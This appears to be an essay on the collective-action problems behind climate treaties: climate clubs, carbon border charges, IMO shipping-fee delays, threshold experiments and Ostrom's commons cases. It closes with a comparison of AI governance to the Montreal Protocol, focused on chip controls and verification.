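Countries' climate pledges would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035. Warming this century is projected to reach 2.6°C under the pledges, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, and 2.8°C under current policies. This year's UN climate summit in Turkey ended in November without an agreement.

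Besides free-riding, the opposition governments face at home helps explain this gap. Barrett, in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, adds that a country may hold back because it has no assurance that others will act. An agreement that enforced everyone's cuts would address both free-riding and this lack of assurance.

Cheaper technology has brought about some of the emissions cuts that a climate treaty would seek. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of the Paris Agreement. In Barrett's example, once acting costs less than 1, each country acts for its own benefit, without the threat of punishment. Germany spent heavily on solar panels when they were expensive, which helped make them cheap for everyone else. Such spending changes other countries' incentives without persuading them to care more.

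### New ways to make cooperation pay

In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, even a small tariff could bring in many countries. *Earth stewardship* compares the tariff to Montreal's trade restrictions, and suggests that a spirit of cooperation could eventually reinforce the club.

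A club needs enough members to make exclusion painful, though. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a public good creates a coordination game at best. A tariff war could leave everyone worse off. Barrett (2008) had warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might seem illegitimate, or that countries might not believe the threat. He preferred separate agreements for different gases and industries. In 2016, governments used the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs.

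The European Union's carbon border charge is narrower than Nordhaus's club. It covers a few products that take a lot of energy to make, such as steel, cement and aluminium. If making a tonne of steel abroad releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €75, the importer owes €150, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A foreign government can charge its steelmakers up to €150 for each tonne they sell to Europe without making their steel more expensive there, and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. That might appeal even to a government that doesn't care about the climate. But the incentive is weak for a country that sells little steel to Europe. The charge also protects European steelmakers from foreign competition, so exporters such as India call it protectionism.

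Powerful countries can also use threats to prevent an agreement. Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved draft rules that would charge ships for emissions above a limit. Before the final vote planned for that October, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). Governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

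On 4 December 2026, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) again put off their decision on shipping emissions rules. Most countries backed the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But members will now negotiate a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), the IMO's head chose not to force a vote because a divided membership would make the rules harder to carry out.

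The fee should be unusually easy to enforce once it exists, because ships need ports and most ports belong to member countries. Getting governments to adopt it is harder. A small country that depends on American trade may want the fee and still vote to delay it. Tuvalu's transport minister blamed "the profits and interests of petrostates and oil companies". That explanation fits the leading opponents, the United States and Saudi Arabia, which are among the largest oil producers, but not every country that gave way to them.

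### When failure means disaster

Barrett's model, like the standard public goods game, leaves out dangers that become disastrous only past a certain point. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied such a danger in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They gave each of 180 German students €40 and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, everyone risked losing whatever they had left, and how likely this was depended on which version of the game they played.

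A fair share was €20, which left €20 to keep. The researchers tested three levels of risk, with ten groups at each:

| Chance of losing everything | Average payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if all pay a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, giving up was sensible because the group as a whole did better by taking the risk. At 90%, a selfish student who expected the others to pay their share would pay too, but half of the groups still failed. Students could see what others had given, but they couldn't talk or make binding promises, so someone who gave less early on had to hope that the others would make up the difference.

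In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let people make proposals and pledges before contributing. Each group had ten players, who could each contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

Most groups avoided the loss when players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

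This happens because uncertainty about the threshold changes the payoffs. With a known threshold, a player who holds back one chip when the group is on course for exactly 150 saves at most €1 and loses €15. With the uncertain threshold, holding back one chip raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player an average of €0.15. Including the €0.05 that every chip pays, an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20 to the person who contributes it. It returns €2 to the group, so the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

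Greater concern for others could rescue them, because someone with an altruism weight above about 0.44 would contribute the chip anyway. Better science could also help by narrowing the uncertain range, since with these payoffs selfish players can sustain cooperation if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Much as the theory predicted, cooperation was likely to succeed when the uncertainty was small and to fail when it was large.

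This helps explain why few governments cut emissions fast enough to meet a temperature limit that nearly all of them endorse. Nobody knows exactly where the climate's tipping points are, and missing the limit by a little may not seem to change much.

### Would states have done it anyway?

Governments usually keep the treaties they sign. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level of emissions, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them far below that.

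The objection also applies to the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein notes that many countries cut CFCs before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the United States used the treaty to impose on the world a level of protection it already enforced at home. If so, a simple comparison of emissions before and after 1987 overstates the treaty's effect.

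The Montreal Protocol still deserves some credit, though it probably changed the behaviour of reluctant countries more than that of the countries that led it. The United States might have cut its own CFCs without a treaty, but that wouldn't have stopped companies from making them elsewhere. India and China had little reason to give up CFCs before the rich countries offered to pay. The treaty also became much stricter after countries had signed, going from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out as the science became clearer and the substitutes improved.

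### Who builds the institution?

Parfit's objection that creating a good rule is itself a public good also applies to treaties. Somebody has to do the research, draft the text and keep negotiating through years of failed meetings, and every country benefits whether or not it helped.

A selfish country may lead such an effort if it is large enough. The United States expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that it had reason to lead even if others contributed nothing. Olson had predicted that small countries would tend to take advantage of a large one in this way. This arrangement is fragile because everyone depends on how one government sees its interests. The United States has also used its power to stop an agreement on shipping.

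Even in the ozone case, some people did more than self-interest required. Molina and Rowland spent years defending their findings against industry attacks, and American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned CFCs in them. No shopper could change their own risk of skin cancer by giving up spray cans. But switching to a roll-on deodorant was easy, and it took far less public spirit than giving up a car would.

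The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had built their own institutions. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes Alanya, a Turkish fishing town where boats had been fighting over the best spots. Local fishers spent about ten years working out a system. Each September they drew lots for the fishing spots, and every day each boat moved one place along the coast, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn had come would see at once if somebody else was there and had every reason to object, so enforcement relied mostly on self-interest.

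A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half of any fines, so he had a financial reason to catch violators, and the village didn't have to rely on herders watching each other out of duty.

These cases are only a partial answer. Ostrom found that such systems tend to last when it is clear who may use the resource, people can monitor each other, and penalties start small, but many global problems lack those conditions. Barrett adds that local groups usually operate under a government. Turkish law gave Alanya's cooperative authority over such matters, but no climate treaty has comparable authority over the United States.

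People may also fail to set up enforcement even when they can. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, an experiment on managing a shared resource, 96% of groups agreed on how to conserve it, but only about a third agreed on a system of penalties. The groups that agreed on penalties typically conserved about 11% more. This doesn't prove that the penalties caused the difference, because more cooperative groups may have been readier to accept them.

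### Which of these conditions AI meets

Researchers have compared AI more often with weapons than with CFCs. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with the successful agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judges it less favourable for cooperation on most of eight dimensions. Dasdan also ranks AI above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how severe the cooperation problem is. The scores are Dasdan's own judgements, and they depend on the assumption that racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do, which Roussel and colleagues dispute.

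A comparison with the Montreal Protocol gives a mixed picture:

| What helped in Montreal | The position with AI |
|---|---|
| The leading country gained even by acting alone | True only if its leaders think racing is very dangerous |
| Industry had affordable substitutes | No safer product yet does everything that the most powerful AI does |
| The largest producer came to support limits | Companies are divided, and some fund candidates who oppose strict rules |
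| Members could withhold something outsiders needed | Advanced chips could play this role |
| Richer members paid poorer ones to join | No comparable fund exists |
| The harm was specific and easy to picture | Experts disagree about what could go wrong and when |

The most important thing missing for AI is probably a substitute product. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers something else. An AI company that stops building stronger models has nothing equally valuable to sell instead, unless safety researchers find a way to make powerful systems reliable at little extra cost. If they did, the company that owned the method might support a law requiring it, much as DuPont supported limits on CFCs.

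The most promising similarity between AI and the Montreal Protocol is that AI depends on chips, which countries can refuse to sell. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an international body that would certify whether countries regulate AI safely. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries and refuse to buy products made with those countries' AI. Like Montreal's trade rules, these restrictions would give a self-interested government a reason to join. Current American controls on chip sales don't give China such a reason, because Washington doesn't offer to lift them if China accepts safety rules.

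AI also has an advantage over CFCs and carbon dioxide, because very few countries can build the most advanced systems. In Barrett's model, two countries can sustain full cooperation however tempting it is to cheat, if they care enough about the future and can see what the other is doing. The United States and China can't yet verify each other's AI development well enough for that. They would also need to expect future chances to punish cheating. A country that cheats on CFCs can still lose trade the next year, but one that secretly reaches superintelligence first may no longer have to fear any penalty.
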